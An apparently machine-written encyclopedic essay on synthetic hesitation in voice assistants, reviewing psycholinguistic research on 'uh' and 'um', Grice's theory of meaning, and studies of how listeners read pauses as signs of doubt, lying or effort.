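# Synthetic hesitation as a misleading signal of uncertainty or deliberation

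## Hesitation as a symptom and as a signal

Synthetic hesitation is the use by speech systems of the pauses, "ums" and drawn-out sounds found in human speech. When people hear another person hesitate, they tend to infer that the speaker struggled to find the answer, has doubts about it, or perhaps gave it some thought. Voice assistants, including ChatGPT's, now make the same sounds, often with no link to how likely the answer is to be right. How much this misleads listeners depends partly on what an "um" is, which psychologists and linguists have disputed for more than half a century.

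Suppose someone asks a friend in what year the Suez Canal opened. The friend may say "1869" straight away, or may say "Um, 1869". Both answers are correct and give the same date. Still, a listener who hears the "um" will reasonably suppose that the friend had to search for the date, and may want to check it before writing it down. That inference rests on a belief about causes: people stall when an answer is hard to retrieve, and such answers are wrong more often. (For people, the belief has decent support.)

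Suppose a voice assistant gives the two answers. From a fluent "1869", a listener learns which date the system produced but very little about how far to trust it. "Um, 1869" may add nothing, because the "um" sounds the same whatever caused it. A designer may have wanted the voice to sound relaxed, or the sound may have covered a network delay. Some component may also have estimated a fair chance of error and triggered the "um" for that reason, in which case the listener has good reason to heed it.

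A hesitation is a silent pause, a filler, a drawn-out sound or a delayed start that interrupts or postpones speech. A filler ("filled pause" in the older literature) is a sound such as "uh", "um" or "hmm" that occupies a pause. Disfluency is the wider class, which also includes repetitions and self-corrections. Response latency is the time between the end of a question and the start of the answer. *Disfluency in dialogue* (Finlayson and Corley, 2012) cites counts of about six disfluencies per hundred words of human speech, with more on unfamiliar topics and before words that are hard to predict.

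The dispute over "um" is about whether it is a symptom or a signal. A symptom is a by-product of a speaker's difficulty, so it is evidence of that difficulty, as a hoarse voice is evidence of a cold. A signal is something a speaker produces to tell a listener something.

### What it means for a machine to be unsure

In older speech systems, a recogniser turns a spoken question into text, a language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next) writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. This chain is usually called a cascade, as in the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025). Newer end-to-end models take in and generate representations of speech directly. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue models, gives as a reason to concentrate on the newer models that a cascade's recogniser discards intonation, leaving the language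 model with only text. Similarly, the synthesiser has only the wording of the reply to work from, unless a designer also passes it some measure of confidence.

A language model is uncertain about an answer to the extent that the answer is likely to be wrong. Its wording and voice may not show this uncertainty. A model that gives the wrong year for the opening of the Suez Canal one time in three can still write "1869" without hedging.

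Researchers do try to put a number on it. They use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, or the agreement among repeated answers, or they simply ask the model for a percentage. The number is well calibrated if it agrees with accuracy, so that claims held with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The most common measure of the mismatch, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

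ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), then gives 40 more at 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%), its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. Real models mostly err by being overconfident, as in the first group. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident only on the easiest.

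Good calibration alone doesn't tell a listener which answers to check. A model that attached 70% confidence to every answer, and got 70% of them right, would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the listener find the wrong answers. For this reason, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) pairs calibration with discriminability, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. An "um" has no percentage attached, so it is more natural to test whether answers that begin with "um" are wrong more often than answers that don't. The cue validity of a feature of speech is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, or sure speakers from unsure ones.

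### "Uh" and "um" as words

The best-known argument that fillers are signals comes from two psychologists, Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*. They set their view against two older ones. Willem Levelt had treated "uh" as a symptom of trouble that the speaker has just detected, with no meaning beyond that. Maclay and Osgood, in 1959, had proposed that a filler keeps other people from interrupting, rather as a cleared throat might. Clark and Fox Tree went further and argued that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words, specifically interjections, like "oh" and "ah". Their filler-as-word hypothesis gives each a definition:

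- **Uh:** a speaker uses it to announce the start, at that moment, of what the speaker expects to be a minor delay in speaking.
- **Um:** a speaker uses it to announce the start, at that moment, of what the speaker expects to be a major delay in speaking.

On this account, people talk on two tracks at once. The primary track carries the business of the conversation, and a collateral track carries remarks about the speaking itself, such as "I mean", "sorry" and, by hypothesis, "um".

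If the definitions are right, more delay should follow "um" than "uh". Clark and Fox Tree checked this in the London–Lund corpus, 170,000 words of face-to-face conversation among British adults, mostly academics, whom linguists recorded between 1961 and 1976, mostly without their knowledge. Among 3,904 fillers, further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time. The pauses after them averaged 0.68 and 0.25 units, where one unit is roughly a beat of the speaker's own rhythm. Much of this difference in length reflects the difference in frequency, because the averages must count fillers with no pause after them as zero. The shortest pause the coders marked counts as 0.5 units, so the average after "uh" could not otherwise be 0.25. When only the pauses that did occur are counted, the averages are roughly 1.1 units after "um" and 0.9 after "uh".

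The contrast also held in messages left on answering machines, where pauses followed "um" 69% of the time and "uh" 33% of the time. No one could interrupt these speakers, which counts against the idea that fillers exist to hold the floor.

An earlier experiment by Smith and Clark had suggested the hypothesis. They asked 25 students 40 factual questions each, all with one-word answers so that the students had no grammar to plan. Asked which sport awards the Stanley Cup, one student waited 1.4 seconds, said "um", waited another second and said "hockey". Across the experiment, the answer itself came 8.83 seconds after the question when the student said "um", 2.65 seconds after when the student said "uh", and 2.23 seconds after when there was no filler. The students apparently had some idea of how long the search would take before they finished it.

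Speakers can also reduce their use of fillers. Lecturers at Columbia University averaged 3.23 fillers a minute when lecturing and 5.18 in interviews, although they paused more in the lectures. People who spoke in time to a metronome produced 2.06 a minute, against 8.98 when they spoke freely at the same overall rate. Recordings of US presidents' inaugural addresses from 1940 to 1996 contain no "uh" or "um". These findings show that speakers don't automatically produce a filler whenever they pause or run into trouble. They are weaker evidence that speakers use fillers to inform listeners, since people can also suppress a cough, which isn't meant to inform anyone.

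Speakers often attach "uh" to the word before it, changing the vowel in "the" so that "the" plus "uh" comes out as "thee-yuh". To do this, a speaker must have planned the "uh" before starting to say "the". If "uh" were only an involuntary sound made when the next word wasn't ready, the speaker would say "thuh, uh".

### The case for a by-product

Daniel O'Connell and Sabine Kowal challenged the timing evidence in 2005. They used acoustic software to measure the silences after "uh" and "um" in six media interviews with Hillary Clinton, whereas the London–Lund coders had judged silences by ear. Usually no silence followed either filler. When one did follow "um", it was too short for them to count as a major delay, and the silences after the two fillers overlapped almost entirely in length. They concluded that a listener could not have used the choice of filler to predict anything.

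O'Connell and Kowal's sample was small and dominated by one speaker. The linguist Mark Liberman's Language Log post *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* (2014) used a corpus of American telephone calls with some 90,000 fillers, about a hundred times as many as in the Clinton interviews. Silence still followed "um" more often than "uh", 74% of the time compared with 49%. But once a silence had begun, its likely duration was nearly identical after either filler, which agrees fairly well with the London–Lund averages when cases with no silence are excluded. Liberman thought the result supported O'Connell and Kowal's argument without establishing the strongest form of their conclusion.

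A month later, in November 2014, Clark and Fox Tree replied on the same blog in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*. Their main complaint was that critics had confused delay with silence. The filler is part of the delay, and often all of it, and "um" takes longer to say than "uh" (45% longer in Liberman's own data). They also stressed that a speaker uses a filler to announce an expected delay, and that the expectation can be wrong. Reworking the published Clinton figures, they found average silences of 340 milliseconds after "uh" and 420 after "um". The difference is statistically significant, but 80 milliseconds is much shorter than a typical syllable, and it is hard to imagine a listener using it.

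Their better point is that the position of a pause matters. A one-second gap between clauses passes unnoticed, but the same gap in the middle of a clause is disruptive, and Liberman had pooled the two. In the London–Lund data, as mid-clause pauses went from shortest to longest, the share with "uh" before them rose from 4% to 10% and the share with "um" from 4% to 21%. This is evidence that speakers foresee long interruptions and mark them with "um". But about seven in ten of the longest mid-clause pauses had no filler before them, so a listener can't infer from the absence of an "um" that no long pause is coming.

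Finlayson and Corley tested more directly whether disfluency is intentional. If people say "um" to tell a listener something, they should say it less when nobody is listening, as earlier researchers had found with hand gestures. Twenty students named pictures in a grid, once alone, believing that a researcher wanted recordings of speech sounds, and once with a partner (secretly working for the experimenters) who had to place matching cards by following their descriptions. The students readily copied the partner's unusual names for certain pictures, so the partner did affect what they said, but made no detectable difference to how disfluent they were. On hard-to-name pictures the students were disfluent 18% of the time alone and 23% with a partner; on easy ones the figure was 9% either way. In a second experiment, with 24 students and blurred pictures, the figures for the hard ones were 31%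 alone and 35% with a partner. Finlayson and Corley concluded that the simplest account is that disfluency is a by-product of difficulty, which listeners use as a cue even though speakers don't intend it as one.

The null result deserves some caution. With both experiments pooled, the estimated effect of a partner is an 18% rise in the odds of being disfluent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15% to a rise of about 65%. More than half of the disfluencies were silences, and only 82 of 690 were an "uh" or an "um", so the experiments provide little evidence about the sounds in dispute. Finlayson and Corley note that speakers might go on signalling out of habit when alone, and say that their finding does not rule out intention. Finlayson (2014), in *Testing the roles of disfluency and rate of speech*, later applied three criteria for a designed signal: speakers produce it regularly,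 listeners can interpret it, and its use varies with what the speaker wants to communicate. Hesitations met the first two, but neither the picture-naming task nor a corpus of task-based dialogues showed any sign of the third.

Other evidence suggests that fillers are signals to a listener. In *Fillers as Signals*, Walker, Risko and Kingstone (2014) had people answer questions from a human or a computer partner, and they used many more fillers with the human. Having another person in the room also had an effect, but it was too small to explain the difference. However, *Do filled pauses serve a ...um... communicative function?* reports that people describing shapes to someone else used more fillers than people talking to themselves only because they said more; the rate per word did not differ. The tasks differ enough that neither result refutes the other.

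Evidence from listeners cannot settle whether fillers are symptoms or signals, though both camps have used it. *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency* (Barr and Seyfeddinipur, 2010) reports a mouse-tracking experiment in which an "um" led listeners to expect the speaker to mention something new, more strongly than a burst of noise in the same place did. Barr and Seyfeddinipur took this to show that listeners treat fillers as signals. Corley and Stewart, in a 2008 review of comprehension studies, agreed that listeners are highly sensitive to hesitations, but saw little evidence that speakers produce them intentionally or that they are words in the usual sense. Clark and Fox Tree answered, fairly, that listening experiments could never show more than this sensitivity, because a listener can respond to a mere symptom just as readily. Evidence about whether fillers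 are words has to come from speaking, and they accused Corley and Stewart of ignoring it.

Overall, the evidence supports the view that speakers have some control over fillers and a modest ability to foresee delays. It is still unclear whether people say "um" for the listener's sake, and the answer may vary with the occasion. Both camps accept that fillers accompany difficulty in human speech and that listeners make use of this link.

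### What an "um" from a machine could mean

This dispute rests on a distinction that the philosopher Paul Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957). His example of natural meaning is "Those spots meant measles". Nobody can sensibly add "but he hadn't got measles", because the spots mean measles only if the patient has it. Three rings on the bell of a bus have non-natural meaning, since they mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. This kind of meaning depends on intention. Roughly, someone means something by an act if they intend it to affect an audience through the audience's recognising that intention. Clark and Fox Tree use "signal" in this non-natural sense.

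If "um" is a symptom, its meaning is natural, so a particular "um" means that the speaker is in difficulty only if difficulty caused it. Suppose a synthesiser adds "um" to one reply in five to sound conversational. This is decorative hesitation, which is machine hesitation that depends on neither the system's uncertainty nor its processing. Because the cause that made the human sound informative is missing, this "um" no more means difficulty than red spots painted on a healthy child mean measles. A doctor who diagnoses measles from the painted spots may know everything about the disease and be wrong only about where the spots came from. On this view, the remedy is to make the sound depend on something a listener would want to know about.

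If "um" is a signal, it announces a delay, so it can be true or false, and somebody must be making the announcement. Grice considered a similar problem with traffic lights. He accepted that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop. He found it unnatural to say that the city corporation meant this by it, but he still thought the meaning involved some reference to somebody's intentions. For a voice assistant's "um", the intentions would most plausibly be those of the assistant's designers.

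Delay-covering hesitation, which fills a real wait, is then true. If an assistant says "um" and takes two seconds to fetch a timetable, the "um" has warned the listener of the delay. By the same standard, a decorative "um" seems false, because the answer is already available. Clark and Fox Tree's reply complicates this because they count the filler as part of the delay, so a machine that spends 400 milliseconds saying "um" has in a thin sense delayed. But under their definition the speaker must also expect a delay, and they hold that anyone who says "um" takes it for granted that there are reasons for delaying. When a system has its next word ready, the delay serves only to make it sound as if it needs the time.

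Grice's other cases show how such a sound can affect a listener without being a signal. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure. A deliberate frown can also convey displeasure, but only if the onlooker thinks the frowner intends to convey it. In another case, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect its owner. Grice denied that the man means anything by the handkerchief, because the plan does not work through the detective recognising his intention. A designer who adds an "um" so that listeners will take it as evidence of thought is closer to this man than to the deliberate frowner, because the effect depends on listeners treating the sound as unplanned.

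### Delay and doubt

Even a true announcement of delay is not, by itself, evidence of whether the answer is right. People in conversation announce delays for many reasons. A guest offered vermouth, whisky or wine says "uh, oh dear" while deciding what to drink, so no fact is in question. An applicant at the end of an interview says that she now has to see "the, uh" and leaves the interviewer to finish the sentence. The *American Heritage Dictionary* of 2000 nevertheless defined "uh" as expressing hesitation or uncertainty and "um" as expressing doubt or uncertainty. Clark and Fox Tree objected that lexicographers had drawn these entries from novelists and playwrights, with no evidence from spontaneous speech.

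On their account, doubt is an implicature, something a hearer infers from the fact that a speaker said a thing in that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* gives the standard test, which is whether the speaker can cancel the implicature without contradiction. If someone says they are low on petrol and a passer-by mentions a station round the corner, the passer-by implies that it is open, but can add "but I don't know whether it is". A speaker can cancel the doubt implied by a filler in the same way. Someone who needed a moment to recall the word can coherently answer, "Um, hockey, and I'm certain of it".

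A listener who infers doubt from "um" therefore needs a further premise about why this speaker would be delayed. If a friend says "um" before answering a question about the Suez Canal, trouble remembering is an obvious possible reason, and it accompanies errors often enough to make the inference worthwhile. With a machine, the premise can fail even when the delay is real. An assistant may say "um" while it waits on a slow connection for a train time that it then reads correctly from the operator's database. It may also give a wrong date for the canal without delay, so it has no wait to signal even though the listener has good reason to doubt the answer.

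## What human hesitation reveals about confidence, honesty and effort

Psychologists have tested how far that premise holds when the speaker is a person. Whether people who hesitate really are less sure, less honest or thinking harder is a separate question from whether listeners believe they are. The answers can differ, because listeners may overlook a useful cue or rely on a poor one. They roughly agree for confidence, but listeners rely on hesitation to judge honesty a good deal more than the evidence supports.

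### Hesitation and the feeling of knowing

Much of the evidence on confidence comes from a quiz that Smith and Clark ran in 1993. Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003) describe its three parts in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*. Students first answered factual questions aloud. They then went back over the questions and rated how strongly they felt that they would recognise each right answer if they saw it, a rating known as the feeling of knowing. Finally, they took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. Smith and Clark could therefore compare how each student sounded, how sure the student felt and what the student knew.

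When students had a lower feeling of knowing, they took longer to answer, used more fillers, ended more often on a rising pitch, and made more face-saving remarks. Smith and Clark suggested two reasons why people might want to show doubt. A plain answer implies that the speaker is sure, so an unsure speaker who gives one misleads the questioner. A speaker who has sounded doubtful also looks less foolish if the answer is wrong. Brennan and Williams (1995) replicated the quiz in the first of the three experiments in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*.

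Swerts and colleagues ran a Dutch version with 20 colleagues and students at Tilburg University, offering a small prize for the most right answers. Of the 800 responses, 704 were answers and 96 were non-answers such as "no idea". The table gives the average feeling of knowing, on a scale from 1 to 7, for responses with and without a filler and with and without a delay. (The published tables have the headings "present" and "absent" the wrong way round, as the accompanying text makes clear.)

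| Response | With filler | Without filler | With delay | Without delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 5.79 | 6.50 | 5.24 | 6.54 |
| Non-answers | 5.00 | 2.64 | 3.81 | 2.40 |

People who delayed before an answer had a feeling of knowing 1.3 points lower than people who didn't, and for fillers the difference was 0.7 points. But hesitant speakers were still well above the middle of the scale. In this quiz an "um" before an answer usually came from someone who felt fairly sure, not from someone who was guessing. (Strictly, the ratings are about recognising the right answer later, which isn't quite the same as confidence in the answer given.)

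Hesitation is more informative when combined with other cues. Swerts and colleagues counted how many marked features each response had, including high pitch at the end, raised eyebrows, a smile or an averted gaze. For answers, the count had a correlation of −0.42 with the feeling of knowing, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how sure people felt. Even someone who could see and hear everything the coders noted would therefore often misjudge a particular answer.

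### Hesitating before "I don't know"

The pattern reverses when people don't give an answer. Those who said "I don't know" straight away had little sense that they would recognise the answer, whereas those who said "um" first had an average score of 5.00 for this feeling of knowing, close to the 5.24 of people who delayed and then answered.

The likely explanation is that both groups were searching their memories, and that people search longer when they think there is something to find. One question was who drew the pictures in *Jip en Janneke*, a famous Dutch children's book illustrated by Fiep Westendorp. One participant just said "no idea". Another said "uh", named Westendorp as the writer, wondered aloud about the drawings and gave up. That person had the right name in memory and would probably have picked it from a list.

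So a delay is evidence of a search, and what it implies about the speaker's knowledge depends on whether the search produces an answer. The averages in the table imply that delays preceded about 17% of answers and 45% of non-answers. Non-answers made up 12% of all responses, but about a quarter of those that followed a delay. For a listener still waiting, a delay was therefore modest evidence that no answer was coming. If none came, the delay was a sign that the speaker knew more than "I don't know" suggests.

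### From feeling sure to being right

A listener usually cares less about how sure the speaker feels than about whether the answer is right. The two are related. In the Tilburg quiz, the average feeling of knowing was 6.55 out of 7 for right answers and 5.29 for wrong ones. But 5.29 is still fairly high, so people felt little doubt about many of their wrong answers.

Koriat's (1995) accessibility model, presented in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, proposes that people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind when they try to recall it, and that they can't directly check whether it is correct. Koriat classified general-knowledge questions by how readily they prompted any answer and by how many of those answers were right. People had a stronger feeling of knowing when a question readily prompted an answer, whether or not they could then recognise the correct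 one. How well that feeling predicted recognition varied greatly with how accurate the answers that came to mind were.

Hesitation can't warn a listener about errors that the speaker doesn't suspect. The Tilburg question about the capital of Switzerland could easily produce such an error. Someone who immediately thinks of Zürich has no reason to hesitate, and will sound just like someone who knows that the answer is Bern.

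Cue validity with respect to accuracy therefore depends on both steps. One way to express it is to take the share of wrong answers that begin with a hesitation and divide it by the share of right answers that do. This ratio determines how much a listener should change their mind:

odds that the answer is wrong after an "um" = odds beforehand × (share of wrong answers with "um" ÷ share of right answers with "um")

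In the Tilburg quiz, 129 answers were wrong and 575 were right, and the published averages imply that about a quarter of all answers contained a filler. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones contained fillers, which fits that total and gives a ratio of about 1.8. Then 29% of the answers with a filler would be wrong, compared with 15% of those without one. Double-checking only the hesitant answers would be a sensible use of a listener's effort, but most of the answers checked would be right, and the listener would miss 77 of the 129 wrong ones. If fillers were equally common in right and wrong answers, the ratio would be 1 and a filler would give the listener no reason to change their mind.

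### What listeners hear

In their second experiment, Brennan and Williams played recordings from their quiz to other people. These listeners estimated "how likely it was that the speaker knew the correct answer" (Corley and Hartsuiker, 2003, *Hesitation in speech can… um… help a listener understand*), a judgment Brennan and Williams called the feeling of another's knowing. Longer delays and rising pitch lowered the ratings of answers, but longer delays raised the ratings of non-answers, a reversal the listeners apparently understood without being told about it.

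Natural recordings can't show what caused the ratings, since a speaker who delays may also sound unsure in other ways. In a third experiment, Brennan and Williams therefore edited the recordings so that the response began after either one second or five. The longer delay made speakers who gave an answer seem less likely to know it, and speakers who gave a non-answer seem more likely to know. Fillers had an effect beyond that of the time they took. An answer after "uh" or "um" got lower ratings than the same answer after a silent pause, and a non-answer got higher ones. "Uh" and "um" had the same effect, which counts somewhat against the view that they are words with different meanings.

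Swerts and colleagues played their own recordings to observers with sound only, video only, or both. In all three conditions, observers could reliably tell responses given with a high feeling of knowing from those given with a low one. They did best with both sound and video, and found answers easier to judge than non-answers.

However, visual evidence doesn't always help. *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures* (Avcı, Özer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hand gestures would make a disfluent speaker seem more knowledgeable. *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* (Dolan, 2025) describes the two experiments. In one, 42 Turkish speakers watched clips of people giving directions, some fluently and some with fillers, repetitions or self-corrections. In the other, 43 people watched an actress deliver scripted directions,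 either fluently or with planned errors and pauses. She kept her hands still, made gestures that depicted what she was describing, or moved her hands in time with her speech. In both experiments, participants rated disfluent speakers as less knowledgeable, and gestures made no detectable difference. The clips lasted only two or three sentences and were all about directions, so gestures may matter more in longer speech or on other topics.

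Listeners respond to the sound of hesitation even when nothing in the speaker's mind caused it. The actress's performance is a useful test of this because her knowledge never changed. She stumbled where the script required it, and participants still inferred that she knew less. The edited delays of Brennan and Williams had the same effect.

*Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (Pon-Barry and Shieber, 2011) tested how accurately listeners judge real doubt by comparing speakers' ratings of their own certainty with how certain they sounded. Twenty speakers each completed 30 sentences, some about public transport in Boston and some with a missing vocabulary word. They could study the incomplete sentence for as long as they liked. The options for the gap then appeared, and 1.5 seconds later a beep cued them to read the whole sentence aloud. Some options were very rare words such as "spoffish",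 and in five items none of the options fitted well, so speakers often had to guess. After each sentence they rated their own certainty from 1 to 5. Five listeners then rated how certain the speaker sounded in each of the 600 recordings.

Speakers rated their own certainty at 2.6 on average, but listeners rated it at 3.5. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.42. In 41% of cases, speakers sounded more than one point surer than they felt, while in only 8% they sounded more than one point less sure. Some speakers sounded as confident as radio broadcasters however sure they felt, and others spoke so meekly that they seemed unsure even when they weren't.

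These results probably understate what listeners can do in conversation. The speakers read aloud after a beep, which gave them little opportunity for revealing delays and fillers, and the listeners didn't know what questions the speakers were answering. When listeners were wrong, they usually heard confidence that the speaker didn't have.

Pon-Barry and Shieber also divided all the ratings into "certain" and "uncertain". Speakers' own certainty matched their correctness in 73% of utterances, and listeners' impressions matched speakers' certainty in 64%. If the two kinds of mismatch were unrelated, a listener who trusted every certain-sounding sentence and rejected the rest would be correct about 56% of the time (0.64 × 0.73 + 0.36 × 0.27), only slightly better than a coin toss.

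### Slow answers and lies

Liars may hesitate because a truthful answer tends to come to mind first, and they have to hold it back, invent an alternative and keep track of both. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) reviews laboratory and field research in which people responded more slowly when they lied. *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021) accepts that lying probably takes more effort, but describes the evidence that this reliably changes behaviour as mixed. Liars tend to speak at a higher pitch and more slowly, but the slowing is less reliable.

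Even a real average difference may be of little use for judging one person. A laboratory can compare many timed responses, but a listener often has a single answer from someone whose normal pace they don't know. Suppose that liars pause before 60% of their denials and honest people before 40%, and that one suspect in five is lying. Of 100 suspects, 12 liars and 32 honest people would pause, so a pause would raise the chance that a suspect is lying from 20% to only 27%. An interrogator who treated every pause as a sign of guilt would accuse nearly three honest people for each liar caught, and would still miss eight of the 20 liars. Liars can also rehearse, and Goupil and colleagues point out that a deceiver may pretend to be at ease.

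Listeners nevertheless treat slowness as evidence of lying. Ziano and Wang tested this in 14 experiments with 7,565 participants. In one, 1,133 people heard recordings in which someone said they had liked a friend's cake, or denied stealing money from their employer. The experimenters inserted a silence of zero to ten seconds before the reply and changed nothing else. A one-second delay made no detectable difference. Compared with an immediate reply, a two-second delay lowered sincerity ratings by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and a five-second delay lowered them by 0.8. Ratings fell no further at ten seconds. The delay explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

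The effect was much larger in a staged police interrogation on video. An actor denied stealing money from work, either immediately or after about five seconds. Viewers judged the suspect guilty 40% of the time after an immediate denial and 73% of the time after a slow one. Average sincerity ratings fell from 3.84 to 2.44. The videos contained no other evidence about the theft, which may be why timing mattered so much. Jurors normally have more evidence, but the result still raises the concern that innocent people could be misjudged for taking a few seconds to absorb an accusation.

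Ziano and Wang also tested why people judge slow answers to be less sincere. Participants who heard slow answers were more likely to think that the speaker was suppressing a first, truthful thought or making something up. When the experimenters led people to believe this without changing the speed of the reply, perceived sincerity fell too. Listeners thus seem to reason much as the researchers do about why lying should take time, though they may overlook the many other reasons for a slow reply.

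Earlier studies disagreed about whether slow speakers seem insincere. A meta-analysis that Ziano and Wang cite found a weak correlation of 0.18 between response speed and perceived sincerity. Some studies found no effect, and one found that slower answers seemed more sincere. Ziano and Wang blame small samples and designs that let other things about the speaker vary along with speed. Their own experiments avoid both problems, though the scenes were mostly brief and involved strangers.

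Listeners may also struggle to tell dishonesty from doubt. Goupil and colleagues investigated this with reverse correlation, a method for inferring what people listen for from their choices among randomly altered sounds. They randomly varied the pitch, loudness and duration over the course of recorded made-up words. Twenty native French speakers heard 880 pairs in each of two sessions, a week apart. Each pair contained two versions of the same word in the same voice. In one session the listeners picked the version that seemed more certain, and in the other the one that seemed more dishonest. The researchers then compared the average properties of the sounds each listener judged more and less certain, and more and less honest, to work out how that listener expected a certain or an honest voice to sound.

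The profiles for certainty and honesty were very similar in pitch, loudness and duration. A fall in pitch made a word sound both more certain and more honest, whereas average pitch had no reliable effect on either judgment. Three further studies, which brought the total to 115 listeners, applied the shared pattern to new recordings. It influenced judgments across languages, and it affected how people memorised the words even when nobody had asked them to judge the speaker. Goupil and colleagues suggest that the pattern is a natural sign of mental effort rather than a learned convention. The made-up words contained no fillers or pauses, so the finding concerns the tone of hesitant speech more than the hesitation itself, but it would explain why an honest person who is unsure can sound dishonest.

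### Effort

Hesitation does reflect some kind of effort. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu, 2023) reviews evidence that speakers slow down and use more fillers when they face choices they hadn't anticipated. Longer utterances contain more disfluencies, and disfluencies tend to occur at the start of an utterance, when the speaker has the most planning to do. Speakers also hesitate more before rare words.

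Much hesitation comes from the effort of putting something into words. A doctor who pauses before naming a drug may have chosen it an hour ago and be trying to remember its name. The pause is good evidence that something was difficult, but weaker evidence that the speaker weighed up the answer. People also differ in how they show difficulty. Dinkar and colleagues describe a study in which some speakers tended to repeat words, while others, who spoke faster, tended to break off and start again. A listener who counts only "ums" would misjudge both groups.

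Observers readily infer thought from delay, and whether they approve depends on what they think the task requires. In research that Ziano and Wang review, people believed that slower recommendations had taken more mental effort. Observers thought better of slow decisions when the choice was difficult, but preferred quick ones when it was easy. They judged people more harshly for agreeing quickly to a morally dubious request than for agreeing slowly, presumably because a pause suggested some reluctance. They gave more praise to people who quickly agreed to do something good. People also preferred faster replies to job offers and in negotiations, where they took a delay as a sign of doubt.

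Some effects of an "um" can be explained without assuming that listeners take it as a sign of effort. Corley and Hartsuiker asked 32 students to press a button for whichever of two pictures a recorded voice named. Half of the instructions had an "um" spliced in just before the name. The "um" sped up responses by 57 milliseconds on average, for common and rare names alike. If listeners had taken it as a sign of difficulty, it should have helped more with rare names. A second experiment, with 22 people, varied difficulty by blurring some of the pictures. The "um" sped up responses by 78 milliseconds for blurred pictures and 53 for clear ones, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Corley and Hartsuiker suggest that an "um" may simply focus attention. It may instead have helped by giving listeners an extra second to look at the pictures, since the inserted sound lasted 1,078 milliseconds.

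### Why one pause has several readings

Imagine someone waits two seconds before replying to a friend. If the friend asked for the capital of Switzerland, the pause suggests a gap in knowledge. If the friend asked whether to leave a secure job, it suggests care, and an instant reply might seem flippant. If the friend asked "Did you like my cake?", a pause followed by "Yes, I did" sounds insincere.

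The difference lies in what the speaker could have needed the time for. Recalling a capital requires a search, and giving advice about a job requires weighing reasons. But a person who has just eaten a cake already knows whether they liked it, so the most obvious use for the extra time is to edit the answer. Dinkar and colleagues describe a similar account of fillers, in which listeners consider the speaker's point of view and look for a plausible reason for the delay. In an example they take from Brennan and Williams, someone asks to borrow a book. If the owner says "um" and then "all right", the borrower may suspect that the owner would rather have refused, not that the owner was unsure of a fact.

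Ziano and Wang found that a delay reduced perceived sincerity less when the answer was socially undesirable. A guest who pauses before admitting to disliking the cake probably didn't spend the pause inventing a polite lie. The effect was also smaller when a question concerned the distant past, because listeners could attribute the delay to the effort of remembering. Telling people to ignore response speed reduced the effect too, so listeners have at least partial control over the inference.

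In one of their later studies, Goupil and colleagues told listeners about the speakers' incentives, including the possibility that they were trying to deceive. This information did not change how listeners used the vocal pattern to judge certainty, but when they judged honesty, they began to differ from one another in how they interpreted the same sounds. The difference makes sense if doubt is easier to infer than dishonesty. A liar may sound strained, but a skilled one may sound relaxed, so a suspicious listener has to decide which kind of liar they might be hearing.

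How people react to a silence also depends on their relationship, as *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* reports. *The Power of Pausing*, a draft paper on everyday conversations such as those between customers and staff, reports that pauses prompt listeners to voice agreement, which leads them to judge the speaker more positively. That effect depends on the listener being able to respond to the speaker, which someone hearing a recording can't do.

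### Replies too fast to fake

Most gaps in conversation are much shorter than the delays in these experiments. The most common gap between turns is about 200 milliseconds, roughly a third of the time people take to name an object. To reply so quickly, a person has to predict how the other's sentence will end and prepare a response before it does.

*Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 322 recorded ten-minute conversations among 66 students, most of whom had never met. Each participant then watched the recording and rated, moment by moment, how connected they had felt to the other person. People felt more connected in conversations with shorter gaps between turns, and at the moments within a conversation when the gaps were shorter. Their partner's speed mattered more than their own. The same link held within 65 conversations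 between close friends.

They argue that gaps of less than 250 milliseconds are too short for conscious control and therefore "cannot be faked", which makes them an honest signal of connection. Someone whose attention has wandered can't decide to give a well-timed and relevant reply, because the moment passes before they can make the decision. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* offers some support, as it found that people whom coders rated as better listeners replied faster, though the association was weak.

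The argument that timing is hard to fake applies only to fast replies. Answering a real question within a fifth of a second takes attention and preparation, but anybody can choose to wait two seconds or say "um". Speed is also more a sign of attentiveness than of knowledge, though Templeton and colleagues caution that people who jump in quickly during an argument may not be listening to each other at all.

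Even for fast replies, the protection covers only live human speakers, because listeners also infer rapport from gaps that software has shortened. In their last study, Templeton and colleagues took short clips from six of the conversations and either shortened the gaps to a fifth of their original length or doubled them. The average gap was 56 milliseconds in the fast versions, 279 in the originals and 557 in the slow versions. When 450 people listened to the clips online, they thought the speakers in the fast versions had enjoyed the conversation more and felt more connected than the speakers in the unaltered ones.

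## How speech systems come to hesitate

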